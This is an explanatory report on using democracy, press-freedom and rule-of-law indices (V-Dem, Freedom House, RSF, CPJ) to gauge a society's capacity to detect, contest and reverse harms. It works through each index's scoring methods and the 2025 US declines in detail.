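# Measuring a society's correction capacity with democracy, press freedom and rule-of-law indices

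## What correction capacity is and which indices might measure it

Indices of democracy, press freedom and the rule of law are yearly ratings of countries. Universities, advocacy organisations and the World Bank publish them, and policymakers, journalists and companies use them to compare countries or to follow one country over time. An index combines many indicators, each a score for a single feature such as media censorship, into one number. Much of the interest in these numbers concerns backsliding, the decline of a country's democratic institutions, usually under elected leaders.

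Correction capacity is a society's ability to detect a harm, contest it publicly and reverse the decision or practice behind it. It is a narrower idea than democracy. Every society makes harmful decisions, but societies differ in how long those decisions last once people start to suffer from them. No index is called "correction capacity", so anyone who wants to monitor it for signs of weakening has to use a measure built for another purpose.

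### Detecting, contesting and reversing a harm

A hypothetical case illustrates the parts of correction capacity. To catch people who draw the pensions of dead relatives, a pensions ministry starts checking its payment rolls against the population register and stops payment wherever the names do not match. Several thousand living pensioners lose their income because clerks once misspelled their names.

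A local newspaper prints the stories of eleven pensioners whose payments were stopped, and the ministry calls the cases isolated errors. The ombudsman, a public official who investigates complaints against government offices, demands the ministry's files and counts 6,200 wrongful stoppages. A pensioners' association sues, and opposition members question the minister in committee. The court rules that the ministry must hear people before it stops their payments, and orders it to pay the plaintiffs. The ministry pays only the plaintiffs. Eighteen months later the governing party loses an election, and the new majority repeals the rule that led to the stoppages and approves the back payments.

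Detecting the problem required a newspaper willing to print the stories and a watchdog with the power to demand files. Contesting the programme required a court that would hear the pensioners, a legislature that asked questions, and an association free to organise. Reversing it required a ministry that obeyed the court, and then an election that the government could lose and did lose. Without any one of these, the outcome would have been different. If the editor had feared for the paper's licence, the public would not have learned of the several thousand stoppages. If the ombudsman's post had been vacant, the eleven anecdotes would have been known, but not the total number of stoppages. If the ministry had ignored the judge, the plaintiffs would have won their case but not received their pensions.

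Institutions can sometimes substitute for one another. A bolder court could have struck down the whole rule and made the election unnecessary. But a society that relies on one such substitute has few other ways to correct mistakes if that substitute fails.

### Why the resilience argument depends on these institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave these institutions a large part in AI policy. They argued that governments should centre that policy on resilience. They took the term from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it in its simplest form as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm".

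Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at resilience largely by elimination. Marchant and Stevens list four approaches to a new technology: risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience. Risk analysis and precaution both require a regulator to know the dangers before release, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is too difficult for AI. Liability applies after the harm, but causes are hard to prove and the threat of lawsuits can discourage development. Resilience means preparing in advance to keep the damage small when harm occurs. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI through export controls, licences or bans on models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor reject it, arguing that the knowledge is already widespread, that enforcement would have to grow harsher as training becomes cheaper, and that a defence that depends on one barrier fails completely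 when that barrier is breached.

This argument relies heavily on correction. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to protect the foundations of democracy, including the free press, and to add early-warning systems, whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of adverse events. Most of these measures help people detect harms, but they achieve little where no court or parliament acts on the findings.

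The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that resilience depends on many public bodies legislating, spending and coordinating, which it says the United States federal government does badly. It also gives an example of a correction that worked. The US government once put export controls on encryption software, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later rolled the restrictions back.

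Kapoor and Narayanan's essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary limits on what companies may release. Correction capacity matters even if he is right, because a licensing authority can also make harmful decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that extraordinary measures tend to bypass the ordinary process that would hold such an authority to account.

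However, Narayanan and Kapoor also count the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding among the harms that AI may amplify. Wrongly stopping pensions doesn't damage the press, the courts or parliament, so they can still correct the error two years later. But a harm that disables those institutions gradually removes the means of correcting it. The political scientist Carolina Plescia says in *Democracy Report 2026*, an article in the University of Vienna's magazine *Rudolphina*, that backsliding becomes much harder to reverse once institutions have suffered damage. A warning is therefore useful only if people can notice, contest and reverse the harm before it disables the institutions.

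### Accountability in three directions

Accountability is the nearest concept that political scientists already measure. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, define it as the constraints that a government faces in practice because it must justify its actions and may suffer sanctions for them. They divide it by who does the constraining:

- Horizontal accountability comes from other state bodies: legislatures, courts and agencies such as an ombudsman.
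- Vertical accountability comes from voters and political parties.
- Diagonal accountability comes from the media and civil society. Journalists can expose misconduct but cannot punish it, so their success depends in the end on courts, legislatures or voters.

In the pension case, the newspaper and the association provided diagonal accountability; the ombudsman, the committee and the court provided horizontal accountability; and the election provided vertical accountability.

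Lührmann and colleagues built an index for each using data from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. The horizontal index includes whether the government complies with court rulings, judges are independent, the legislature questions and investigates officials in practice, and the executive respects the constitution. The vertical index covers the share of people who may vote, the quality of elections, and the freedom of opposition parties to form and act. The diagonal index draws on censorship, self-censorship, harassment of journalists, repression of civil society groups, and freedom of discussion.

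Measuring the three types of accountability separately is useful because they often change at different times or by different amounts, and a single democracy score blends those changes together. In South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 with attempts at reform from above. Diagonal accountability began to improve only in 1990, after the release of political prisoners, and vertical accountability reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections. Decline can be as uneven. In 2025, V-Dem's index of legislative constraints on the US executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1, while its index of judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84 (Nord, Altman and colleagues 2026, *Democracy Report 2026*). The election components did not change, partly because experts re-rate them only in election years.

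Accountability still differs from correction capacity in two ways. Accountability concerns sanctions, whereas correction concerns changing the harmful decision. Voters can vote out a government and keep its worst programme, and a parliament can repeal a programme without punishing anybody. Lührmann and colleagues also restrict their measure to the executive branch, but many harms begin in companies, and a society has to be able to correct those too.

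### The main indices

Five publishers produce the most cited ratings. V-Dem draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, according to Nord and colleagues. Freedom House, an American organisation, used 134 analysts and 28 expert advisers for the 2026 edition of its annual survey, *Freedom in the World*, according to its *FAQ*. Reporters Without Borders, based in Paris, campaigns for journalists, and the World Justice Project, a non-profit organisation in Washington, studies how people experience the law. The World Bank mostly combines data that others have collected. The last column of the table gives this report's own judgment, which the publishers don't claim, about which steps of correction each index touches.

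| Index and publisher | What it rates | Who rates | Scale | Publication | Steps it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem dataset, V-Dem Institute | Elections, courts, legislatures, media, civil society | Country experts, with some factual data | 0 to 1 for the main indices | March | Detect, contest, reverse |
| *Freedom in the World*, Freedom House | Political rights and civil liberties | Analysts and advisers, with staff making the final decision | 0 to 100 | March in 2026 | Detect, contest, reverse |
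| World Press Freedom Index, Reporters Without Borders | Conditions for journalism | Press-freedom specialists who answer a questionnaire, plus a tally of abuses | 0 to 100 | Around 3 May | Detect; contest in part |
| Rule of Law Index, World Justice Project | Limits on government, corruption, openness, rights, justice | Members of the public and legal experts who answer surveys | 0 to 1 | Usually October | Contest, reverse; detect in part |
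| Worldwide Governance Indicators, World Bank | Six dimensions, including voice and accountability, and the rule of law | Other organisations, whose data the Bank combines | Traditionally about −2.5 to +2.5 | Usually autumn | All three, indirectly |

The World Bank's sources have included ratings from the other four publishers, so its indicators are not independent of theirs, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Lührmann and colleagues also note that, when they wrote, the World Bank's Voice and Accountability index drew on one to nineteen sources per observation, and that critics doubted the result measured one consistent concept.

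None of the five publishers set out to measure correction capacity. Freedom House (2026) says it assesses the rights and freedoms that individuals enjoy in practice, not the performance of governments as such. Its scores still reflect events that bear on correction, such as the kind of peaceful handover the pensioners were waiting for. *Freedom in the World 2026* (Freedom House, 2026) moved Malawi from Partly Free to Free after an incumbent president lost an election, accepted defeat and handed over power.

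Each index therefore measures a proxy, something that usually but not always accompanies correction capacity. A free press may be too poor to investigate anything. Independent judges may be six years behind with their cases, which is too late to help an elderly pensioner. A national score also describes institutions in general, so it can hide the fact that a country corrects harms to pensioners quickly but rarely corrects harms to migrants.

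### Validity, timeliness and false alarms

A proxy must first be valid, meaning that its score must move with what it stands for. Lührmann and colleagues check whether the indicators match the definition (content validity), whether the index agrees with related measures (convergent validity) and whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts (construct validity).

V-Dem's expert-coded democracy score for Turkey fell steeply after 2012, while an index by the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng stayed nearly level from 2000 to 2020. Little and Meng use observable indicators that require little judgment, such as whether an incumbent won re-election. In *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion*, Baron, Blair and colleagues (2024) compared both measures with a dataset of political events. The number of events rose sharply in 2013, when the government violently repressed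 large protests, and in 2016, when it responded to a failed coup with a state of emergency and widespread arrests. Such repression can leave term limits and the list of legal parties unchanged, so Baron and colleagues conclude that the observable indicators probably understated the decline. The expert score looks like the better proxy for correction capacity here, because people who fear arrest are less likely to challenge the government.

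A valid score can still be published too late for repair. The test of timeliness compares the time left for repair with the detection lag, which is the time from an act of erosion to the first published score or list that shows it. The 2026 edition of *Freedom in the World* appeared in March and covered January to December 2025. For an act in January 2025, the lag was therefore about fourteen months, even if the analyst recognised its importance that same week.

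The rate of false alarms also matters, because a monitor soon loses its audience if it often warns of declines that do not occur. Most year-to-year changes are small. In a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues, four of V-Dem's principal investigators point out that the liberal democracy scores of 175 out of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change between 2024 and 2025. A monitor that reacts to every dip will often be wrong, but waiting for a large fall leaves less time to act.

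A warning can be correct even if no lasting decline follows. V-Dem listed South Korea as a backsliding country in its 2025 report, and a year later Nord and colleagues placed it close to the threshold for counting as democratizing. President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law in December 2024, but parliament voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. Counting V-Dem's warning as a false alarm would be a mistake, because the danger was real and the country's institutions corrected it.

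## How V-Dem and Freedom House turn judgments into scores

For 2025, V-Dem cut the United States' score on its Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) by 24 percent, while Freedom House lowered the country's score by 3 points on a 100-point scale. Both organisations rely on specialists' judgments of the same twelve months, but they collect those judgments differently and apply different arithmetic to them. Anyone who uses the scores to track correction capacity needs to know how much of a reported fall reflects change in the country's institutions and how much comes from the arithmetic.

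### Five experts and one question

In a question that bears directly on correction, V-Dem asks expert coders, who are country specialists, to judge how likely the legislature is in practice to investigate the executive for unconstitutional, illegal or unethical conduct. They answer on a scale from 0 to 4.

V-Dem describes each step of its scales in words. On the scale for violence between civilians at an election, for example, a 3 means a few isolated acts in which nobody died, and a 1 means significant violence in limited parts of the country, with perhaps a few deaths. Such scales are ordinal, which means the steps have an order, but the distance from 1 to 2 need not equal the distance from 3 to 4.

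V-Dem seeks at least five experts for every question in each country and year (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026, *Methodology*). In the latest round, it recruited an average of 5.1 for each country and subject area. About 85 percent of the experts are academics. At least three of the five should be nationals or permanent residents of the country, unless this would endanger them or V-Dem cannot find qualified people independent of the regime. V-Dem excludes candidates with close ties to a party, senior officials or a politically affiliated think tank. The experts work alone, and V-Dem keeps their names secret. They also score their confidence in each rating from 1 to 100.

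V-Dem combines the five ratings with an item response model, which estimates a country's true position from the ratings of experts with unequal standards. One expert's "somewhat" may be another's "not really", and some experts are more careful than others, so a simple average would depend on who gave the ratings. The model comes from educational testing, where agencies use it to estimate a pupil's ability from answers to questions of unequal difficulty.

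The model assumes that each country has a position on a smooth scale that nobody can observe directly. Each expert perceives this position with some error and picks the category into which the perceived value falls. In its standard form, the probability that an expert chooses category k is:

Pr(rating = k) = Φ(b(tₖ − z)) − Φ(b(tₖ₋₁ − z))

- z is the latent score, the country's true position on this question in this year. All experts who rate that country and year share the same z.
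- tₖ is the expert's threshold at the top of category k. Above it, the expert moves to the next category. The lowest category has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit.
- b is the expert's reliability. The higher it is, the smaller the expert's errors tend to be.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a normally distributed error falls below a certain value.

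Suppose a legislature's true position is 0.5. For expert A, category 3 covers everything from 0 to 1.5. Expert B is stricter, with category 2 running from −0.5 to 1 and category 3 starting at 1. If both have a reliability of 2, A has an 82 percent chance of giving a 3 and B has the same chance of giving a 2, so they will probably disagree even though they are rating the same legislature. Expert C has A's thresholds but a reliability of only 0.5, and has a 29 percent chance of giving a 3, so C's rating contains much less information.

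V-Dem has only the ratings, so it estimates the latent scores and each rater's thresholds and reliability together from how the raters agree and disagree. If B gives a 2 year after year where the others give a 3, the model places B's thresholds higher and treats B's 2 much like their 3. If C's ratings vary without any relation to the others', the model gives them less weight.

With only five ratings, the model also needs starting assumptions. One is that experts' thresholds don't differ too much. For each country and year, the model starts from the experts' average, weighted by their stated confidence, and then adjusts the estimate to fit the evidence. Coppedge and colleagues chose this over the more usual neutral starting point, which could pull very good and very bad countries towards the middle.

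### Making countries comparable

Most V-Dem experts rate a single country. If all five experts on one country are strict, their low ratings look just like those of lenient experts on a country with a weaker legislature. More ratings of the same country cannot solve this problem, so V-Dem needs experts on different countries who have also rated the same cases.

V-Dem links the standards of experts on different countries partly through bridge coding, in which an expert rates at least one additional country over many years. Between 600 and 700 experts, roughly one in eight, have done this. When the same person rates both Peru and Chile, for example, V-Dem can connect the standards of the experts on each country.

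Anchoring vignettes do the same for experts who don't know any of the same countries. A vignette is a short description of an invented case, with everything an expert needs to answer the question. For the question about investigations, it might describe a parliament whose committee summoned a minister over secret payments, held two hearings and never published a report. An expert on Peru and an expert on Latvia can both rate this parliament. If one tends to give such cases a 3 and the other a 2, the difference comes from their standards, and the model can adjust for it. V-Dem introduced vignettes in 2015 and 2016 with 116 cases for 31 questions, and has since extended them to nearly all questions that experts answer, though experts can choose not to rate them.

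Coppedge and colleagues concede that even extensive bridge coding does not fully solve the problem, because the overlaps are still sparse. To give the bridge coders more weight, V-Dem treats a run of years in which no expert changed a rating as a single year. The remaining weakness is tolerable for monitoring correction capacity. Comparing the United States with Latvia depends heavily on these adjustments, but comparing it with itself a year earlier depends on them much less, as long as mostly the same people rate both years.

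For each question, V-Dem reports a best estimate and a credible interval, normally 68 percent. This means the true score has a 68 percent chance of lying within the interval if the measurement model is correct. The interval widens when experts disagree or when few of them have rated the case. It does not account for errors that all the experts share, which are covered later in the discussion of bias.

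V-Dem also converts the estimates back to the original scale. A country with a 90 percent probability of being a 4 and a 10 percent probability of being a 3 receives 3.9. On the 0 to 4 scale, Nord and colleagues put the United States at 3.7 for legislative investigations in 2023 and at 2.3 in 2025. Its score for executive oversight, a related indicator, fell further, from 3.2 to 1.4.

Nord and colleagues describe both as congressional oversight. However, in its release statement for the 2026 data, V-Dem's steering committee describes executive oversight as the work of bodies other than the legislature. If the committee is right, the larger fall is in oversight by watchdogs, the American counterparts of the ombudsman in the pension case. That would fit the events of 2025, when President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

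### The formulas for the two democracy indices

To build an index from these indicators, V-Dem first groups those that describe the same thing. A factor analysis, which estimates what several related measures have in common, turns each group into a component between 0 and 1, such as legislative constraints on the executive. V-Dem then combines the components with fixed formulas, applying each formula to 900 random draws from the plausible values of every component. It reports the median and the 68 percent interval of the results, so the final index reflects the uncertainty about individual indicators.

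The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) has five components: elected officials (O), suffrage (S), clean elections (C), freedom of association (A), and freedom of expression with alternative sources of information (E). The formula is:

EDI = ½ (O × S × C × A × E) + ½ (O/8 + S/8 + C/4 + A/4 + E/4)

The first half multiplies the components, so a zero on any of them makes the product zero. The second half is a weighted average, so strength in one area offsets weakness in another. The average gives less weight to elected officials and suffrage because a country can score well on them by meeting formal criteria.

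Coppedge and colleagues argue for multiplying because universal suffrage is worth little if the government rigs the count. They also argue for averaging, because Switzerland before 1971 was less undemocratic than Italy under Mussolini. Switzerland denied women the vote in national elections but let them organise, strike and read an independent press, while people in Italy lacked those freedoms.

The LDI combines the EDI with a liberal component (L), which is the plain average of three parts: legislative constraints, judicial constraints, and equality before the law and individual liberty.

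LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × L

V-Dem chose an exponent of 1.585 so that a country with an EDI of 0.5, roughly the minimum for calling it an electoral democracy, and a perfect score on the liberal component would receive an LDI of 0.5. The exponent also makes courts and civil liberties add less to the score where elections are poor.

### The United States through the formulas

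Between 2024 and 2025 the EDI for the United States fell from 0.84 to 0.74 and the LDI from 0.75 to 0.57. Legislative constraints fell most among the components that Nord and colleagues report:

| Component | Feeds into | Earlier score | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints | LDI | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Freedom of expression | EDI | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberty | LDI | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
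| Judicial constraints | LDI | 0.90 (probably 2024) | 0.84 |
| Freedom of association | EDI | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

The drop in legislative constraints amounts to 29 percent of the 2024 value, which Nord and colleagues round generously to a third. Elected officials and suffrage have not moved in fifty years, and the calculation below takes both as 1. The published EDI of 0.74 then implies about 0.90 for clean elections, a value carried over from the 2024 vote. The EDI for 2025 works out as follows:

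- Multiplied half: 1 × 1 × 0.90 × 0.91 × 0.73 = 0.60
- Averaged half: 0.125 + 0.125 + 0.225 + 0.2275 + 0.1825 = 0.885
- EDI: (0.60 + 0.885) / 2 = 0.74

Working backwards from the 2024 EDI in the same way gives about 0.89 for freedom of expression that year. From 2024 to 2025, the multiplied half therefore fell by about 0.15 and the averaged half by only about 0.05. The same expert ratings would have produced a fall three times as large under pure multiplication as under pure averaging. Coppedge and colleagues note that alternative formulas correlate with the official one at 0.94 to 0.99, so the choice of formula should matter little for ranking countries, but it can still change how serious a one-year fall appears.

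For the LDI, the three parts of the liberal component average (0.61 + 0.84 + 0.82) / 3, or 0.76, and V-Dem publishes 0.75. An EDI of 0.74 raised to the power of 1.585 is 0.62. The formula then gives:

0.25 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.62 × 0.75 = 0.575

V-Dem publishes 0.57, a difference small enough to come from rounding. The 2024 scores imply a liberal component of about 0.89. If only the liberal component had fallen, the LDI would have dropped by about 0.09, and if only the EDI had fallen, by about 0.10. About half of the drop in the LDI therefore came from weaker checks and legal protections, and the other half came from a lower EDI, mostly because freedom of expression declined.

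V-Dem's 68 percent intervals for 2025 run from 0.51 to 0.62 for the LDI and from 0.69 to 0.79 for the EDI. Doubling their width gives rough 95 percent intervals. The wider LDI interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.68, well below the 2024 score of 0.75, while the wider EDI interval extends up to 0.84, which was the 2024 score. This test is crude because it ignores the uncertainty in the 2024 scores and the fact that many of the same experts probably rated both years. Still, the evidence for a real decline is clearly stronger for the LDI.

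An LDI decline this large is also rare. V-Dem's steering committee counts 25,464 country-years since 1789, and only 36 show a larger one-year drop. The largest was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940, when Germany invaded.

V-Dem averages the three parts of the liberal component because it regards them as substitutes for one another, which makes the score less useful as an early warning. If Congress stopped checking the president altogether and the other two parts stood at 0.9, the liberal component would still be 0.6. A strong court can sometimes make up for a passive legislature, as it could have done in the pension case, but it can't hold a minister to account in committee or repeal a harmful but lawful rule.

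### Whether the accountability indices fit better

Lührmann and colleagues built indices of horizontal, vertical and diagonal accountability that avoid some of this blending. These indices use the same kind of expert ratings as the LDI, so they are not an independent source, and the points above about thresholds and reliability also apply to them.

The diagonal and horizontal indices are still a better guide to correction capacity than the LDI. Suppose one government silences the newspapers but leaves the courts alone, while another packs the courts but not the newsrooms. Both countries might lose 0.08 on the LDI. In the first, the diagonal index would fall and the horizontal one would hold, indicating that people will find it harder to detect harms but can still win lawsuits over the harms they know about. In the second, people can read about harms but will struggle to stop them. The two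 countries need different repairs, and a reader could not identify them from the LDI alone.

The American scores for 2025 divide along the same lines. The falling scores for legislative investigations and compliance with court rulings belong to horizontal accountability, and those for media freedom and harassment of journalists belong to diagonal accountability. V-Dem recorded little change in elections and parties, which belong to vertical accountability. On this evidence, voters kept their power to reverse a decision at the next election, but the means of stopping it before then weakened.

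The LDI does include some useful measures that the accountability indices lack. Its part on equality before the law includes access to justice, predictable enforcement of laws, and a rigorous and impartial public administration. The pensioners needed all of these because they had to reach a court and then deal with officials who applied its ruling to everyone. Horizontal accountability covers whether courts can restrain the government, but that restraint doesn't help a person who cannot afford to sue.

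The best way to measure correction capacity with V-Dem is therefore to read the three accountability indices side by side, together with the indicators for access to justice and impartial administration. Merging them all into one number would bring back the problem with the LDI. Even then, none of these ratings measures how long a correction takes.

### How Freedom House scores a country

Freedom House asks fewer questions than V-Dem and uses simpler arithmetic. It gives each country 0 to 4 points on each of 25 indicators and adds up the points, for a maximum of 100. Ten indicators cover political rights, for up to 40 points, and fifteen cover civil liberties, for up to 60. The two totals count equally in deciding whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

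For each country Freedom House covers, an analyst drafts a report and proposes a score for every indicator. The analysts then defend their proposals at review meetings with outside advisers and Freedom House staff. The participants aim for consensus, and the staff make the final decision. The previous year's score is the starting point and normally changes only if something that happened during the year justifies it.

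Freedom House thus deals with a harsh analyst through discussion, while V-Dem uses statistical estimation to adjust for a harsh expert. One advantage of discussion is that an adviser who knows the region can object that a neighbouring country lost no points for the same conduct, and the analyst has to give reasons. Freedom House also publishes reports explaining its view of each country, which are more useful to a newspaper or a parliamentary committee than the numbers that V-Dem's anonymous experts mostly provide.

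V-Dem has its experts score countries separately because their disagreement shows how uncertain a score is. Freedom House settles disagreements by consensus before publication and reports a single figure, which leaves out the information needed to calculate an uncertainty interval. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a different group of analysts would have lowered the United States' score by 1 point or by 6.

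### Why Freedom House took off only 3 points

The United States' Freedom House score fell from 84 to 81 in the 2026 edition, though the country remained Free. According to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), this is its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002. Freedom House cited gridlock in Congress together with unilateral action by the executive, threats and reprisals for political speech, and weaker safeguards against corruption. V-Dem's experts recorded much the same developments in Congress and in freedom of expression, so the two organisations agree on the direction and on most of the causes.

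Some of the gap comes from the way people quote the figures. V-Dem's 24 percent is the drop as a share of the earlier score, and the equivalent for Freedom House is just under 4 percent. On a 100-point scale, the LDI fell by 18 points and the Freedom House score by 3, a gap of 15 points.

V-Dem's formula accounts for most of the gap. The LDI has eight components, five from the EDI and three from the liberal component. A plain average of all eight would have fallen from about 0.925 to 0.85, or 7 points out of 100 instead of 18. This estimate uses the published figures, and the values worked out above where V-Dem's reports give none for 2024. So if V-Dem added up its components as Freedom House does, about 11 points of the 15-point gap would disappear. The calculation is rough, but better inputs are unlikely to change the order of magnitude.

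The remaining 4 points have more to do with what Freedom House measures. Its 25 indicators include freedom of movement, property rights and other matters that Congress's passivity does not directly affect. Congress's failure to check the president falls mainly under one broad indicator, whether elected representatives determine government policy, which is worth at most 4 points. Freedom House also awards only whole points on each indicator, so a deterioration too small to justify losing a full point doesn't change the score. A net loss of 3 means three steps down across the whole list. Analysts also start from last year's scores, which makes them more cautious about changing them.

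The timing of earlier declines also differed between the two indices. Freedom House had been lowering the United States' score under presidents of both parties, from 93 in 2005 to 84 in 2024. V-Dem's LDI fell from 0.85 to 0.73 during Trump's first term and had recovered to 0.79 by 2023. V-Dem's 2025 drop therefore reversed a recovery and reflected new damage, while Freedom House's continued a long decline.

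The two organisations also disagree about how the American decline compares with others. In V-Dem's data it was the largest in the world that year, about three times the size of the next one. In Freedom House's data seven countries lost more, led by Guinea-Bissau with 8 points after soldiers overthrew the government and armed men destroyed ballots, and another seven lost the same 3 points as the United States. Because the LDI formula multiplies the electoral and liberal components, the same drop in the liberal component lowers the LDI of a country with an EDI of 0.84 about twice as much as that of a country with an EDI of 0.30. The American decline in V-Dem's data was therefore so large partly because the country started near the top.

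None of this shows up when researchers compare the indices across countries at one time. Coppedge and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between the EDI and Freedom House's ratings of political rights. Two indices can agree almost perfectly on which countries are freer, such as Norway over Russia, and still differ widely on how far a country declined last year, which is what matters when they are used as an alarm.

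V-Dem's approach is closer than Freedom House's to how correction works. Correction usually needs several institutions at once, as in the pension case, and V-Dem's formula reacts strongly when one of them fails because it multiplies component scores. Freedom House adds up 25 indicators, so good scores on unaffected freedoms obscure the failure. But multiplication also magnifies mistakes. If experts rate freedom of expression too low, the error distorts the entire index. Freedom House's score is steadier but less useful as an early signal, because a change in one indicator has little effect on the total.

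The categories alone help even less. After 2025, Nord and colleagues no longer classified the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years, while Freedom House still rated it Free. V-Dem's component scores are more informative than either label because they show that the legislature and the watchdogs weakened much faster than the courts.

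## How press-freedom monitors score countries

In the pension case, correction began with a local newspaper. Courts and legislatures mostly respond to harms that someone has brought to them, so when nobody detects a harm, they have nothing to act on. Jodie Ginsberg heads the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), an American organisation. In The Tibet Post's *China was the world’s worst jailer of journalists in 2025*, she says that corruption goes unchecked when governments silence reporters.

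Media freedom is also one of the rights that have declined most. *After 20 Years of Global Decline* (Freedom House, 2026) compares the 25 indicators of Freedom House's annual survey over two decades. The global averages fell furthest for personal expression (17 percent), media freedom (15 percent) and due process (15 percent). These averages don't show which right fell first in any country. Freedom House also has only one indicator for media freedom, so following detection closely requires a monitor that specialises in the press.

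### The questionnaire and the tally of attacks

Reporters Without Borders, usually called RSF after its French initials, scores 180 countries and territories from 0 to 100. It defines press freedom as the ability of journalists to select, produce and spread news in the public interest without political, economic, legal or social interference and without threats to their physical and mental safety. RSF's *Methodische Hinweise zur Erstellung der Rangliste der Pressefreiheit* (2026) gives the current method. The score is the plain average of five indicators:

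- Political context (35 questions): whether the media can resist political pressure, and whether they have support in holding politicians to account.
- Legal framework (26 questions): censorship, legal sanctions, protection of sources, and impunity for people who attack journalists.
- Economic context (26 questions): favouritism in state subsidies, and pressure from advertisers and owners.
- Sociocultural context (22 questions): smears against journalists, and taboos on certain subjects.
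- Safety (15 questions, plus a tally of abuses): physical, psychological and professional harm.

Journalists, academics and human rights defenders answer the questions. Within each indicator every question counts equally. The tally makes up a third of the safety indicator and therefore a fifteenth of the whole score, or 6.7 points out of 100. RSF has converted it into a score with the same formula since RSF's *Méthodologie détaillée du Classement mondial de la liberté de la presse* (2022):

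Abuse score = 100 / (1 + x), where x = 0.15 × (weighted sum of abuses) / log₁₀(population)

A killing has a weight of 100 and an abduction 50. A detention has a weight of 25 if it lasts less than a year and up to 50 if it lasts longer. Closing or ransacking a newsroom has a weight of 1.

In a country of 10 million people, log₁₀(population) is 7. If nobody attacks a journalist all year, the abuse score is 100. One killing makes x equal to 15/7, or 2.14, and cuts the abuse score to 32, which lowers the overall score by about 4.5 points. A second killing lowers it by less than one point more. Imprisoning one journalist for a month lowers the overall score by 2.3 points, while closing a newspaper lowers it by 0.14. A government would have to close 25 newsrooms to lower its abuse score as much as it would by jailing one reporter for a month. These weights make sense as a ranking of cruelty, but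 a measure of how well a society can detect problems should give more weight to closing a newspaper than to jailing one reporter for a month.

The logarithm also adjusts very little for population. India has roughly 35 times as many people as Afghanistan, but its divisor is only about a fifth larger. If both countries had the same number of attacks per inhabitant, India's abuse score would be far worse. In *Press freedom index*, Rajpurohit (2023) asked why Afghanistan outranked India that year and whether autocracies look safer for journalists. The tally can account for at most 6.7 points of the gap between any two countries' scores.

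The index normally describes the calendar year before publication. RSF updates a country's data if a war, a coup or a sudden increase in repression changes conditions before the index appears, as it did in 2022 for Russia, Ukraine and Mali. Gradual change, such as a government buying one newspaper every few months, would be unlikely to trigger an update.

### The 2022 redesign and the results for 2026

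RSF's scores from before 2022 are not comparable with the current ones. According to DW Akademie, the earlier scale ran from 0 (best) to 100 (worst), and the questionnaire covered six criteria. RSF then weighted the questionnaire results by the intensity of the abuses, so attacks could affect the entire score, according to RSF's *The World Press Freedom Index*. The redesign introduced the five indicators and confined the tally of abuses to one of them. There was also an earlier break in the scores, and QoG, a data collection at the University of Gothenburg, keeps the first eleven years as a separate series in its *Press Freedom Index (methodology for 2002-2012)*.

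RSF (2026) announced that press freedom was at its lowest in 25 years, with 52.2 percent of countries in the two worst categories, "difficult" (40 to 55 points) and "very serious" (below 40), compared with 13.7 percent in 2002. RSF changed its method twice between those years, so the comparison can't establish the size of the decline. The direction of the change is more credible, because Freedom House also found a long fall in media freedom.

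Changes over one year are more reliable. Euronews (2026) reported that press freedom declined in 100 of the 180 countries. The legal indicator fell more than the other four and worsened in 110 countries. RSF blames national security laws and abusive lawsuits that people in power bring to wear down reporters. Norway ranked first for the tenth year running, and Eritrea ranked last. Niger fell 37 places, the steepest drop, and the United States fell seven places to 64th. RSF attributes the American decline partly to President Trump's attacks on journalists and deep staff cuts at the agency that funds Voice of America and other international broadcasters.

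The legal decline affects publication as well as detection. A newspaper facing a ruinous lawsuit may still learn about the pensioners, but its lawyers may advise against publishing the story.

### Counts of jailed and killed journalists

CPJ's prison census lists each journalist in jail for their work at 12:01 a.m. on 1 December. *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* reports 330 for 2025. Such a list requires less judgment than a questionnaire, and readers can dispute individual cases. But it provides little information about most countries. China, Myanmar and Israel together held 109 of the 330, according to figures reported by Reuters (2026).

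A one-day census also omits journalists whom a government jails and releases within the year, as CPJ acknowledges in *Journalist jailings near record high in 2024* (2025). In June 2025 the United States detained Mario Guevara, a Salvadoran journalist who had covered a protest against Trump, and deported him before the census date, according to Nova News' *Imprisoned journalists exceed 300 for fifth consecutive year*. RSF did take his detention into account in its 2026 index. CPJ has since closed much of this gap by including in its database every verified case of a journalist held in government custody for more than 48 hours from December 2024 onwards, according to its *Journalist jailings imperil a free press worldwide* (2026).

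Later discoveries change the totals. CPJ's *In record year, China, Israel, and Myanmar are world’s leading jailers* put the number of jailed journalists in 2024 at "at least 361", but a year later CPJ gave 384 for the same date. The number fell by 14 percent in 2025 compared with the revised figure, but by 9 percent compared with the original one. The smaller decline is the fairer estimate, because CPJ will probably find more cases for 2025 too.

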